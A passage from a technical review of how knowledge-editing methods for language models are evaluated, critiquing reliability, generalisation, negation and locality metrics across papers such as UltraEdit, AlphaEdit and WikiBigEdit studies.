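| WISE | 47.9% → 19.3% | 37.9% → 7.3% | 51.2% → 27.4% | 46.3% → 23.1% |

On Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit scores higher than GLIME on both datasets under teacher forcing but lower on both under free generation. On MQuAKE, its free-generation score is also below that of WISE, whose teacher-forced score is barely half as high as AlphaEdit's. GLIME's score on ZsRE with Qwen2.5 still drops by more than half from teacher forcing to free generation, so the extra training doesn't reliably close the gap.

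Most of GLIME's advantage in reliability seems to come from repeating earlier edits. In a test on MQuAKE with Llama-3.1, removing the repetition lowered free-generation reliability from 83.0% to 65.7%, whereas removing the preference training lowered it only to 82.6%. The preference training raised the other scores much more. Repetition doesn't help every method, though. When Jung and colleagues added it to AlphaEdit, reliability fell from 60.4% to 53.0%.

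The string-matching rule inflates some of these scores. GLIME scored 83.0% on MQuAKE under the rule but 77.5% with GPT-4o as the judge. A basic fine-tuning method on Qwen2.5 scored higher under free generation (14.0%) than under teacher forcing (5.7%), the opposite of the usual pattern, possibly because of broken output. In one printed example, a model edited with WISE answers every question, including one about who founded the Tudor dynasty, by repeating "Canada" several times. The rule would count that as a success on any edit whose target is Canada.

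### How far practice has changed

The next table shows what lies behind the main reliability scores in eight papers from 2025 and 2026 that test streams of edits. Where a paper's description is unclear, its published numbers often show which kind of scoring it used:

| Paper | Scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | token match and LLM judge, side by side | stated |
| Thede and colleagues | probably token match | evaluation software, scores before editing |
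| Gu and colleagues | token match, with a judge for ZsRE only | scores before editing |
| Li and colleagues | LLM judge on full replies | stated |
| Wang and colleagues (HiEdit) | partial credit by token | 36.6% on ZsRE before editing |
| *HoReN* | probably a test that ends at the target's length | GRACE at 0.99 or above on three models |
| *More Edits, More Stable* | same as Gu and colleagues' main metric | identical scores for UltraEdit |
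| Jung and colleagues | token match and free generation | stated |

Three of the eight papers include free generation in their main results, and a fourth uses it as an additional check on one dataset. The selection is small and is not a survey, but it suggests that the older scoring was still common in 2026, more than a year after the WILD results appeared. Two of those three papers introduce an editor, and both editors were designed to do well at free generation. Jung and colleagues also average their teacher-forced and free-generation scores into one overall score, which partly restores the inflation that free generation was meant to remove.

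Papers that do use free generation don't yet agree on how to run it. Here are three results for AlphaEdit on ZsRE, all with 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained as assistants:

| Source | Edits | Updates to the model | Test | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 20,000 | 200 | judge, replies of up to 512 tokens | 58.5% |
| Jung and colleagues | 743 | 743 | target appears within 16 tokens | 53.8% |
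| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | judge, full reply with step-by-step reasoning | 18.7% |

The longest stream has the highest score, perhaps partly because it has the fewest updates. The prompts probably matter as well, since Li and colleagues ask the model to reason before answering, which gives it more opportunity to return to the old fact. Their judge looks for one final answer, while Gu and colleagues use instructions that also count repetition as a failure. A fair comparison between a new editor and AlphaEdit therefore requires running both through the same test, because a free-generation score published in another paper could be 40 points too high or too low.

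## Testing whether an edit carries over to other questions

Reliability covers only the wording used in the edit, even when it is scored strictly. People will also ask about the same fact in other words, or ask questions whose answers depend on it. Benchmarks test whether the edit carries over by using rewordings, questions that combine facts, and, more rarely, prompts that deny or challenge the new fact.

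### Rewordings usually keep the subject's name

Researchers make rewordings in three ways. ZsRE uses back-translation, CounterFact fills the subject's name into hand-written templates, and newer benchmarks use a language model. One of WikiBigEdit's worked examples for GPT-4o-mini rewords "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" as "By whom was the Mona Lisa painted?"

Most rewordings of an edited question keep the subject's name. Rewordings made from templates always do, and Thede and colleagues filter out any that don't. UltraEditBench doesn't require its rewordings to include the name.

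The name matters because it is the cue that many editors rely on. Locate-then-edit methods work on the numbers that the model computes at the last token of the name. If *k* stands for those numbers at the layer being edited, and W for the layer's weights, the editor looks for a change Δ such that

(W + Δ)k ≈ m

where *m* is an output that makes the target likely. Another question containing the same name will usually produce a similar *k*, so it tends to trigger the edit whatever else it asks. A rewording that keeps the name can't reveal this, because its correct answer is the target anyway.

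A high score on rewordings shows that the edit works for more than one exact string, which not every editor achieves. Gu and colleagues report that after 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3, UltraEdit scored 90.1% on the edit prompts and 87.4% on the rewordings.

### Persona and two-hop questions

WikiBigEdit's persona questions change the style much more than ordinary rewordings do. In an invented example, a pirate might ask, "Arrr, what colour be the tower they call Turnberry Lighthouse?" The name and the answer stay the same.

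Two-hop questions combine two edited facts without naming the entity that connects them. One example asks for the highest point of the country where Josef Novak is a citizen. The model has to work out that the country is Hungary to reach the answer, Kékes. Some of these questions may be hard for anyone to understand. One of the worked examples given to the question-writing model is "Who owns the instance of Intelligent Land Investments?", with "Entrepreneur" as the answer.

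Thede and colleagues report that retrieval scored 78.64% on rewordings and 66.16% on personas. The rewording score is below the 82% to 86% that individual models averaged on each time step's own edits. This may be because the rewording score includes older edits, on which retrieval gets worse as the store grows.

On two-hop questions, retrieval did barely better than the unedited models, probably because these questions don't name the entity that links the two facts. It found the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both only 10% of the time. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

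UltraEdit shows a similar pattern after 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits. The table gives scores before and after editing, by a metric that almost certainly gives partial credit:

| Model | Rewordings | Personas | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 29.1% → 66.6% | 26.5% → 56.9% | 21.8% → 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% → 70.2% | 35.5% → 62.3% | 29.9% → 35.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5% → 73.5% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 26.4% → 35.6% |
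| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% → 65.9% | 28.4% → 54.7% | 22.1% → 32.7% |

Editing adds 32 to 38 points on rewordings and 26 to 34 on personas, but only 6 to 11 on two-hop questions. The resulting two-hop scores are still the best of any editor in the comparison. RLEdit reached 28.1% on Llama-3, less than two points above the unedited model.

After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama-3 scored 63.2% on the edit prompts and 0.01% on the two-hop questions. An inability to combine facts can't fully explain this gap, because the unedited model scored 26.4% on the two-hop questions. Either the edits damaged the model's handling of longer questions or something went wrong in the test.

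### Reversed relations and other consequences

MQuAKE and RippleEdits also test what follows from an edit. According to a comparison by Chen and colleagues, MQuAKE covers rewordings and multi-hop questions, while RippleEdits covers multi-hop questions, reversed relations and alternative names for the subject. Their own benchmark, UNIEDIT, combines these tests and adds others:

| Test | Edit | What the model should now complete |
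|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | PL/Lua follows the paradigm of procedural programming | A language that follows this paradigm can be *PL/Lua* |
| Other name for the answer | Hugo Distler composed *Die Weihnachtsgeschichte* | Its composer is *August Hugo Distler* |
| Multi-hop | The nebula PN Jo 1 is in the constellation Cepheus | The nebula's constellation shares a border with *Cygnus* |

Reversed relations are a useful check on editors that depend on the subject's name, because the name is the answer and no longer appears in the question.

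Chen and colleagues made single edits to Llama-3.1-8B and got these results:

| Editor | Reliability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 51.8% |
| IKE (puts facts and examples in the prompt) | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| SERAC (sends related questions to a small second model) | 99.0% | 83.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 69.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% |
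| Transformer-Patcher | 73.0% | 49.8% |

GRACE, ROME and Transformer-Patcher score the same as the unedited model on generality, or slightly lower. The two best editors learn from UNIEDIT's training data how edits should carry over.

The unedited model's high generality score comes from lenient scoring, which counts an answer token as correct if it is among the model's five most probable tokens. The yes-or-no questions ask whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. The instructions for writing them require the answer to be "Yes" every time, so a model that always answers "Yes" would pass.

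### Negated prompts

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding the word "not" to a prompt changes an edited model's answer. They compared nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Each method made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The edits came from CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact. The researchers also made the other methods protect earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, which may be why MEMIT doesn't collapse here as it does in other studies.

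One CounterFact edit changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues made each edit in a positive and a negative form, then tested both forms with both kinds of prompt:

| Combination | Statement used for the edit | Test prompt | Should the model say "English"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive edit, positive test | … is English | … is | yes |
| Positive edit, negative test | … is English | … is not | no |
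| Negative edit, negative test | … is not English | … is not | yes |
| Negative edit, positive test | … is not English | … is | no |

They scored all four by how often the model gave the target, with an exact token match required. High scores are therefore good when the edit and test agree, and bad when they don't. Here are the results of positive edits on Llama-3, with the positive test first and the negative test second:

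| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE | Wiki-Counterfact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 97.4% → 76.3% | 95.6% → 88.6% | 73.9% → 8.0% | 91.4% → 63.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% → 73.1% | 94.2% → 87.5% | 65.4% → 4.2% | 91.4% → 53.4% |
| EMMET | 97.0% → 76.7% | 95.4% → 87.3% | 65.1% → 8.2% | 77.9% → 52.4% |
| MEMIT | 98.2% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 87.0% | 77.5% → 6.2% | 96.7% → 60.0% |
| NAMET | 98.4% → 70.2% | 95.6% → 86.4% | 78.3% → 6.2% | 96.0% → 59.2% |
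| PMET | 97.0% → 76.0% | 96.4% → 87.6% | 73.8% → 7.2% | 91.3% → 64.9% |
| PRUNE | 97.8% → 69.4% | 95.2% → 85.8% | 78.0% → 5.4% | 96.2% → 60.2% |
| RECT | 98.4% → 69.2% | 95.1% → 86.0% | 76.6% → 5.0% | 96.4% → 60.3% |
| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7% → 66.9% | 93.6% → 83.0% | 69.8% → 5.4% | 94.6% → 56.9% |

The next table gives the lowest and highest scores among the editors for all four combinations. The Qwen results for MQuAKE leave out AlphaEdit:

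| Model and dataset | Positive edit, positive test | Positive edit, negative test | Negative edit, negative test | Negative edit, positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 96–98% | 76–86% |
| Llama-3, ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 94–96% | 82–92% |
| Llama-3, Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 59–74% | 34–56% |
| Llama-3, MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 77–96% | 67–82% |
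| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 65–94% | 52–75% | 65–93% | 63–82% |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 63–97% | 53–89% | 36–95% | 36–93% |
| Qwen2.5, Wiki-Counterfact | 6–62% | 2–15% | 11–48% | 4–42% |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 38–72% | 26–54% | 24–68% | 29–64% |

Liu and colleagues overstate the failure when they write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. In their own Wiki-Counterfact results, Llama-3 gives the target on only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts after a positive edit. These low rates don't prove that the model handled the negation correctly, because any other continuation also counts as avoiding the target.

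### True-or-false questions

In a second test, the model acted as a fact-checker and had to judge a statement of the new fact, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", with one word. The correct answer after the edit is "True". Each cell gives accuracy for Llama-3, then Qwen2.5:

| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE | Wiki-Counterfact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 68.1% / 29.9% | 62.3% / 55.4% | 62.5% / 14.2% | 31.9% / 16.3% |
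| AlphaEdit | 76.5% / 31.2% | 70.9% / 47.3% | 65.8% / 16.8% | 33.5% / 16.8% |
| EMMET | 46.1% / 27.0% | 64.6% / 45.6% | 64.1% / 14.7% | 16.3% / 74.1% |
| MEMIT | 64.6% / 37.3% | 64.4% / 48.8% | 60.9% / 13.6% | 32.8% / 14.9% |
| NAMET | 62.1% / 36.3% | 64.9% / 49.9% | 58.0% / 14.5% | 32.4% / 16.0% |
| PMET | 69.1% / 28.7% | 68.8% / 52.8% | 64.6% / 12.9% | 34.2% / 11.9% |
| PRUNE | 63.8% / 32.7% | 64.7% / 49.6% | 62.4% / 14.8% | 31.6% / 15.4% |
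| RECT | 64.2% / 35.2% | 63.2% / 48.7% | 61.2% / 14.3% | 32.1% / 14.6% |
| MEMIT-LTI | 54.4% / 28.2% | 60.0% / 48.7% | 45.8% / 18.8% | 20.8% / 15.5% |

Most of these scores are far below reliability on the same edits. The exceptions include four on Qwen2.5 where accuracy is higher than reliability. For example, EMMET has 38.2% reliability on MQuAKE but 74.1% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' filtering of the answers also lowers accuracy. They drop statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, because those answers can't be credited to the edit. As they describe the rule, however, statements that went from true to false stay in and count as failures. Suppose a model calls 40 of 100 statements true before the edit. Afterwards, it still calls 30 of those true but calls the other 10 false, and it now calls 36 of the remaining 60 true. Their rule gives 36 out of 70, or 51%.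 Counting only the statements that the model called false before the edit gives 36 out of 60, or 60%.

The correct answer to every statement in this test is "True", so a model that always outputs "True" would get a perfect score. Adding statements of the old fact, which should now be labeled "False", would lower its score.

### A learned shortcut, or ordinary trouble with "not"?

Liu and colleagues infer that editors link the name to the answer and mostly bypass the words that relate them. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

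The formula for locate-then-edit methods makes this plausible. Because *k* depends only on the text up to the end of the name, it is the same whether the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" ends there or continues with "not". The edit pushes the output equally towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can adjust for "not".

But models may repeat an answer under negation even without editing. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight unedited models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so most often, for 57% of facts from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 86.5% of those from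 RippleEdits. Larger commercial models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases.

Liu and colleagues didn't run the unedited models on the negated prompts. They used answers from before editing only to filter the true-or-false test. Their results therefore can't show how much of the failure comes from the edits.

A rough comparison suggests that much of the failure on prompts containing "not" may not come from editing. For Llama-3 after a positive edit, dividing the negative-test score by the positive-test score gives about 68% to 79% on CounterFact, 89% to 93% on ZsRE and 58% to 71% on MQuAKE. These are close to the 57% and 86.5% for the unedited Llama-3.1, though the models and prompts differ. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Editing makes the target very probable, so an edited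 model might fail on these prompts more often than usual even if it stored the new fact in the normal way.

Negative edits followed by positive tests are better evidence for a shortcut because the test prompts contain no "not", so difficulty in reading a negated question can't explain the result. Editing "is not English" into Llama-3 makes it answer the plain CounterFact prompt with the false target 76% to 86% of the time. The low true-or-false scores also come from prompts without negation, but they still need a control because a model told to be a strict fact-checker may reject many facts it knows.

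Other studies of editing do include unedited models. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after AlphaEdit had written negated facts into them. Editing slightly improved their handling of negated text but didn't fix the problem. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (2026) uses an unedited model and two further controls: random weight changes of matching size, and a run in which each edit gets another fact's target. With one fine-tuning method, the run with swapped targets reproduced all of an apparent editing effect, so the researchers attributed the effect to the fine-tuning procedure.

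A suitable control for the negation test would be to put facts that the unedited model already gets right into the same "is not" prompts and record how often it still gives the same answer. The difference between that rate and the rate for edited facts would be attributable to editing.

### How firmly the model holds a new fact

An edited model may give the new answer when asked directly but not when a task depends on the fact or when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they included the unedited model as a baseline.

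The study compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt, and the second was AlphaEdit. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used this fact by asking it for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that agreed with the fact, and having a second model argue against it for four turns. They also checked whether the model's internal activity for the false fact resembled its activity for true statements.

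AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often establishing one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting did well on the practical tasks, but the model tended to give up the fact under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the facts in both kinds of test, except when those facts contradicted basic knowledge. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

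The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which makes single-sentence edits, because each false fact was a description several paragraphs long that the researchers had to split into separate edits. The successful method also needs far too many documents for a long stream of edits, since 1,000 facts at 40,000 documents each would require 40 million.

### Which tests follow long streams

Few of these tests have been part of a really long run. The table gives the largest number of edits in the studies covered here:

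| Test | Largest run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 2 million edits | Gu and colleagues |
| Personas | about 500,000 edits | Gu and colleagues |
| Two-hop questions, specialised editors | 17,000 edits | Gu and colleagues |
| Two-hop questions, retrieval and LoRA | about 500,000 edits | Thede and colleagues |
| Negated prompts and true-or-false questions | 2,000 edits | Liu and colleagues |
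| Use in tasks and resistance to challenge | one implanted fact at a time | Slocum and colleagues |

UltraEdit's persona scores fell to between 51% and 56% in the 500,000-edit run, but Gu and colleagues give no two-hop scores for that run. Chen and colleagues also ran UNIEDIT on sequences of edits. Most editors got worse as edits accumulated, but SERAC kept much of its generality.

Testers can check whether an edit withstands a challenge without running a four-turn debate. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses prompts that state the new answer, express disbelief and ask the model to reconsider. This adds only one short reply per edit, so testers could run it on a sample of edits at the end of a long stream.

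## Testing whether everything else stayed the same

Papers use "locality" and "specificity" for three different measures of whether an edit left unrelated answers unchanged. Only one compares the edited model with the original.

### Three measures with one name

*Agreement*, the standard form of locality, is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is true.

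The *reference score* compares the edited model's answer, M(uₜ), with bₜ, the answer that the dataset records for the unrelated question uₜ:

reference score = (1/N) Σ match(M(uₜ), bₜ)

The *neighbour score* comes from CounterFact. A neighbour is another subject for which the edit's old answer is true. The score is the share of neighbour prompts for which

P(old answer | uₜ) > P(new answer | uₜ)

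An unedited model scores 100% on agreement by definition. It usually scores lower on the other two measures, so an edited model's results on those mean little without the unedited model's scores for comparison.

The three can disagree about a single question. One CounterFact edit printed by Meng and colleagues moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. One of its neighbour prompts is "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", for which the recorded answer is Ankara. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the next token (the numbers are invented):

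| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ankara | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Turkey | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Glasgow | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The original model answers Istanbul and the edited model answers Ankara, so the edit fails on agreement. It passes on the reference score, which the original model failed, so the edit seems to have improved the model. It also passes on the neighbour score because Ankara is still more likely than Glasgow, even though the probability of Glasgow has quadrupled.

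*Fast Model Editing at Scale* describes an edit that changed a model's answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. After the edit, the model also named him as the vice president. The paper defines locality as a small change in the model's probabilities, but it reports drawdown, the fall in accuracy on other questions. The model got the vice president wrong before the edit too, so drawdown on that question is zero, whereas agreement between the answers before and after the edit would count the change.

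### Where the unrelated questions come from

ZsRE pairs each edit with an unrelated trivia question. In one record, the edit concerns the year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned, and the question asks when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues instead queried Wikidata for other subjects that had the same original answer as the edited subject, because they expected an edit to spill over to subjects that the model represents similarly. For an edit about Gazi University, these subjects include the Turkish Red Crescent and a Turkish television channel.

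The choice of questions affects how much damage a test can find. These are results from Meng and colleagues for single edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Editor | ZsRE, reference score | CounterFact, neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 24.2% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 23.2% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 24.1% | 37.9% |
| KE, an earlier learned update network | 24.9% | 30.9% |

KE has the highest score on ZsRE, where all the scores are within two points of each other, but the lowest on CounterFact by a wide margin. Meng and colleagues concluded that ZsRE's score is not a sensitive measure of damage. The two columns also use different measures, so the choice of questions may not fully explain the contrast.

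WikiBigEdit uses questions whose subject and relation resemble those of the edit but whose answer is different. Thede and colleagues drew these questions both from facts that had stayed the same between snapshots and from facts that had changed. The edits also come from the changed facts, so the stream of edits may teach the model the answers to some of the "unrelated" questions.

UltraEditBench bases its unrelated questions on other Wikidata facts. Gu and colleagues require each question to have nothing to do with the edited fact and not to contain its own answer. They don't require its subject or relation to be similar to the edited fact's, and they don't say whether the fact it tests can appear elsewhere in the dataset as an edit.

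### What the unedited model already gets wrong

A reference score can measure preservation only if the model gave the reference answer before editing. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with only 33% of the 2,000 recorded ZsRE answers that Liu and colleagues sampled for their 2026 paper on locality. On the other 67%, an edited model that kept its original answer would still be scored as wrong.

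On a version of CounterFact, the unedited model's answer matched the recorded one on 51% of prompts. The neighbour score hides the mismatches because it checks only whether the model rates the recorded answer above the new one. On the other 49% of prompts, the unedited model still did so 81.2% of the time. It could pass without knowing where the Turkish Historical Society is, as long as it rated Ankara as more likely than Glasgow.

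### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the reference answers and compare the two models directly. Their test has three steps:

1. Give the original model an unrelated question and record the probability of every token in its vocabulary as the next one.
2. Do the same with the edited model.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

One way to do the third step is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P₀(w) as the original model's probability for token w and P(w) as the edited model's:

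KL = Σ P₀(w) × log(P₀(w) / P(w))

Each term compares the two probabilities for one token and weights the result by how likely the original model found that token. In the Ankara example, the four terms, using natural logarithms, are:

| Token | P₀ × log(P₀ / P) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 0.50 × log(0.50 / 0.30) | 0.255 |
| Ankara | 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.40) | −0.086 |
| Turkey | 0.15 × log(0.15 / 0.10) | 0.061 |
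| Glasgow | 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.20) | −0.069 |
| Total | | 0.16 |

The total is never negative, even though individual terms can be. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and has no upper limit, so a value such as 0.16 is hard to interpret on its own.

Top-k overlap is easier to read. The tester lists the k most probable tokens for each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

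top-k overlap = (number of tokens on both lists) / k

Here the top-1 overlap is 0%, because Ankara has replaced Istanbul in first place. The top-2 overlap is 100%, because both models have the same two cities in their top two. The top-3 overlap is 67%, because Glasgow has replaced Turkey. The measure ignores the order within each list and the size of the probabilities, so it helps to report more than one value of k.

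Both measures are practical for a long stream of edits. The tester runs the original model once before editing begins, saves its output for each question and compares it with the final model's output. Top-10 overlap on 2,000 questions requires storing only 20,000 tokens.

The main limit of these measures, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they compare the models only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. If the original and edited models both start with "The", top-1 overlap is 100% even if they go on to name different cities. Conversely, a model that wrote "The answer is Ankara" before editing and writes "Ankara" afterward fails on top-1 overlap even though its answer is the same.

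### Weakening the protection on purpose

To find out which measures respond to damage, Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, whose formula includes a weight, λ, for protecting other knowledge. A lower λ lets the edits disturb more of what the model already stores. They varied λ around its usual value of 15,000 and made 2,000 edits each time:

| λ | CounterFact, neighbour score | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | ZsRE, reference score (token match) | ZsRE, top-1 overlap |
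|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

Between the strongest and weakest protection, the CounterFact neighbour score falls by less than three points, while top-1 overlap falls by 21 points. A reader who saw only the neighbour score would think λ hardly mattered. On ZsRE, the reference score is higher after all of these runs than before editing, even in runs where the edited model's most probable next token matches the original model's on fewer than a third of the questions.

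In Liu and colleagues' own results, the neighbour score puts the settings in almost the right order, which doesn't support their description of existing measures as only weakly correlated with the strength of protection. The score's weakness on Llama-3 is that it changes so little, though on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it changes much more, from 85.5% to 68.5%.

Using λ as the standard also somewhat favours the new measures. MEMIT's protection term penalises changes to the edited layer's outputs for other text, and KL divergence and top-k overlap also measure change, so some agreement is expected. Liu and colleagues concede that λ doesn't fully determine how well the model retains other knowledge.

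Liu and colleagues applied all 2,000 edits in a single batch. In a stream of edits, each update shifts the internal values that the next update relies on, which would have made the effect of λ harder to isolate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the measures behave over thousands of successive updates.

### Which editor preserves the most

The measures also disagree about which editors do the least damage. Liu and colleagues compared ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five of them show the pattern:

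| Editor | CounterFact, neighbour score | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | ZsRE, reference score (token match) | ZsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| WISE | 83.4% | 97.7% | 39.3% | 53.1% |
| MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 84.1% | 62.4% | 48.0% | 13.8% |
| RLEdit | 49.2% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 1.7% |

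On ZsRE, AdaEdit has the best reference score of the five editors and the second-worst overlap. RLEdit comes last on both measures, and the other four editors rank in exactly opposite orders on the two. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit is within a point of MEMIT on neighbour score but more than five points behind it on top-1 overlap.

To see whether each measure ranks the editors consistently, Liu and colleagues used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of editors and checks whether both datasets put the same one ahead:

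τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Across the two datasets' rankings of the ten editors, the average τ was 0.10 for the older measures, which are based on recorded answers, and 0.82 for the new ones, KL divergence and top-k overlap. If there are no ties, the share of the 45 editor pairs ranked the same way is (1 + τ)/2. The datasets therefore agreed on about 55% of pairs with the older measures, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and on about 91% with the new ones. The gap in τ was similar on Qwen2.5 (−0.18 against 0.72) and smaller on GPT-2 XL (0.11 against 0.62).

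Two details make the 0.10 figure less striking. It is the average of 0.28, for whole-answer match, and −0.09, which compares CounterFact's neighbour score with a different measure, ZsRE's token match. Four of the ten editors (MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT) also score almost identically, so their order depends on tenths of a point. MEMIT's top-1 overlap on ZsRE is 43.6% in one of the paper's tables and 46.0% in another, apparently with the same settings. Consistent rankings also don't prove that a measure is right, since it could be wrong in the same way on both datasets.

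### A preservation score that rises

The results for UltraEdit show what can happen when a paper reports only a reference score. Gu and colleagues describe their specificity metric as a test of whether the model retains unrelated knowledge, and they treat higher scores as better. On UltraEditBench, the scores were:

| Model | Unedited | 20,000 edits | 2 million edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 22.20% | 64.03% | 76.44% |
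| Mistral-7B | 31.11% | 67.26% | 77.09% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.24% | 68.73% | 78.05% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.35% | 64.10% | 76.01% |

If editing had preserved unrelated answers, Llama-3's score would have stayed near 27%. Instead it nearly triples, so many of the model's predictions on these questions must have changed. Gu and colleagues don't discuss this, so what follows is an inference from their tables.

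The first jump most likely came mainly from the model learning the format of the answers. In six of the seven examples that Gu and colleagues print, Llama-3's unedited output starts with the beginning of the subject's name, such as "Olivier" for a question about Olivier Renard's citizenship, and in the seventh it starts with "The". An assistant begins a full sentence this way, so the model gets the first token of every short answer wrong. Edits that train it to start with the answer itself would raise its score on any question in the same style.

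Results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that Gu and colleagues also use, suggest the same thing. Its answers are labels that mark a claim as supported or refuted. Llama-3's score on unrelated claims rose from 0.26% to 67.14% after 20,000 edits. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the initial score can hardly reflect the model's ability to judge claims. The model probably wasn't producing the labels until the edits taught it to.

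If format is the cause, scores should rise most where the unrelated questions look like the edits. The next table gives the change in points from the unedited model to the model after 20,000 edits, or 17,000 for WikiBigEdit:

| Model | ZsRE | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −0.3 | +4.6 | +41.8 | +63.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.7 | +4.5 | +36.2 | +82.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +10.6 | +9.6 | +41.5 | +66.9 |
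| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.5 | +10.6 | +37.8 | +66.7 |

ZsRE's trivia questions differ most from its edits, and its scores change least. Only Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 gain on ZsRE, and they are the two models trained as assistants, which are more likely to start with a full sentence. In Liu and colleagues' tests, whole-answer match on ZsRE's unrelated questions rose from 0.2% to about 5% after editing with MEMIT, which also fits a switch to shorter answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* had already suggested in 2021 that edits might "serve as task specification", to explain why accuracy on other questions barely fell.

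Format can't be the full explanation, because a model that starts its answer in the right place still has to choose the right word. But many of the answers are easy to guess. People make up 45% of UltraEditBench, and a model that has seen thousands of edits about them may learn which professions and nationalities are most common. It may also learn the dataset's spelling conventions.

The further rise between 20,000 and 2 million edits may have another cause. By 2 million edits, the stream has covered essentially the whole dataset, so if the unrelated questions ask about facts that appear elsewhere as edits, the edits have already supplied the answers. The generality scores are consistent with this. The gap between the unrelated and generality scores was 7 to 13 points after 20,000 edits, but only about a point or less on all four models after 2 million (on Llama-3, 78.05% for unrelated questions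 and 79.11% for generality), as would be expected if both sets of questions were about edited facts.

None of this shows that UltraEdit damages unrelated knowledge. The reference score can detect severe damage. On ZsRE with Llama-3, it fell from 38.9% to 22.9% with AlphaEdit and to 9.1% with fine-tuning, but rose to 49.5% with UltraEdit. However, the score can rise even when a model loses some of what it knew. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 unrelated questions correctly before editing. If it then misses 20 of those but answers 25 others correctly, its score rises to 45%.

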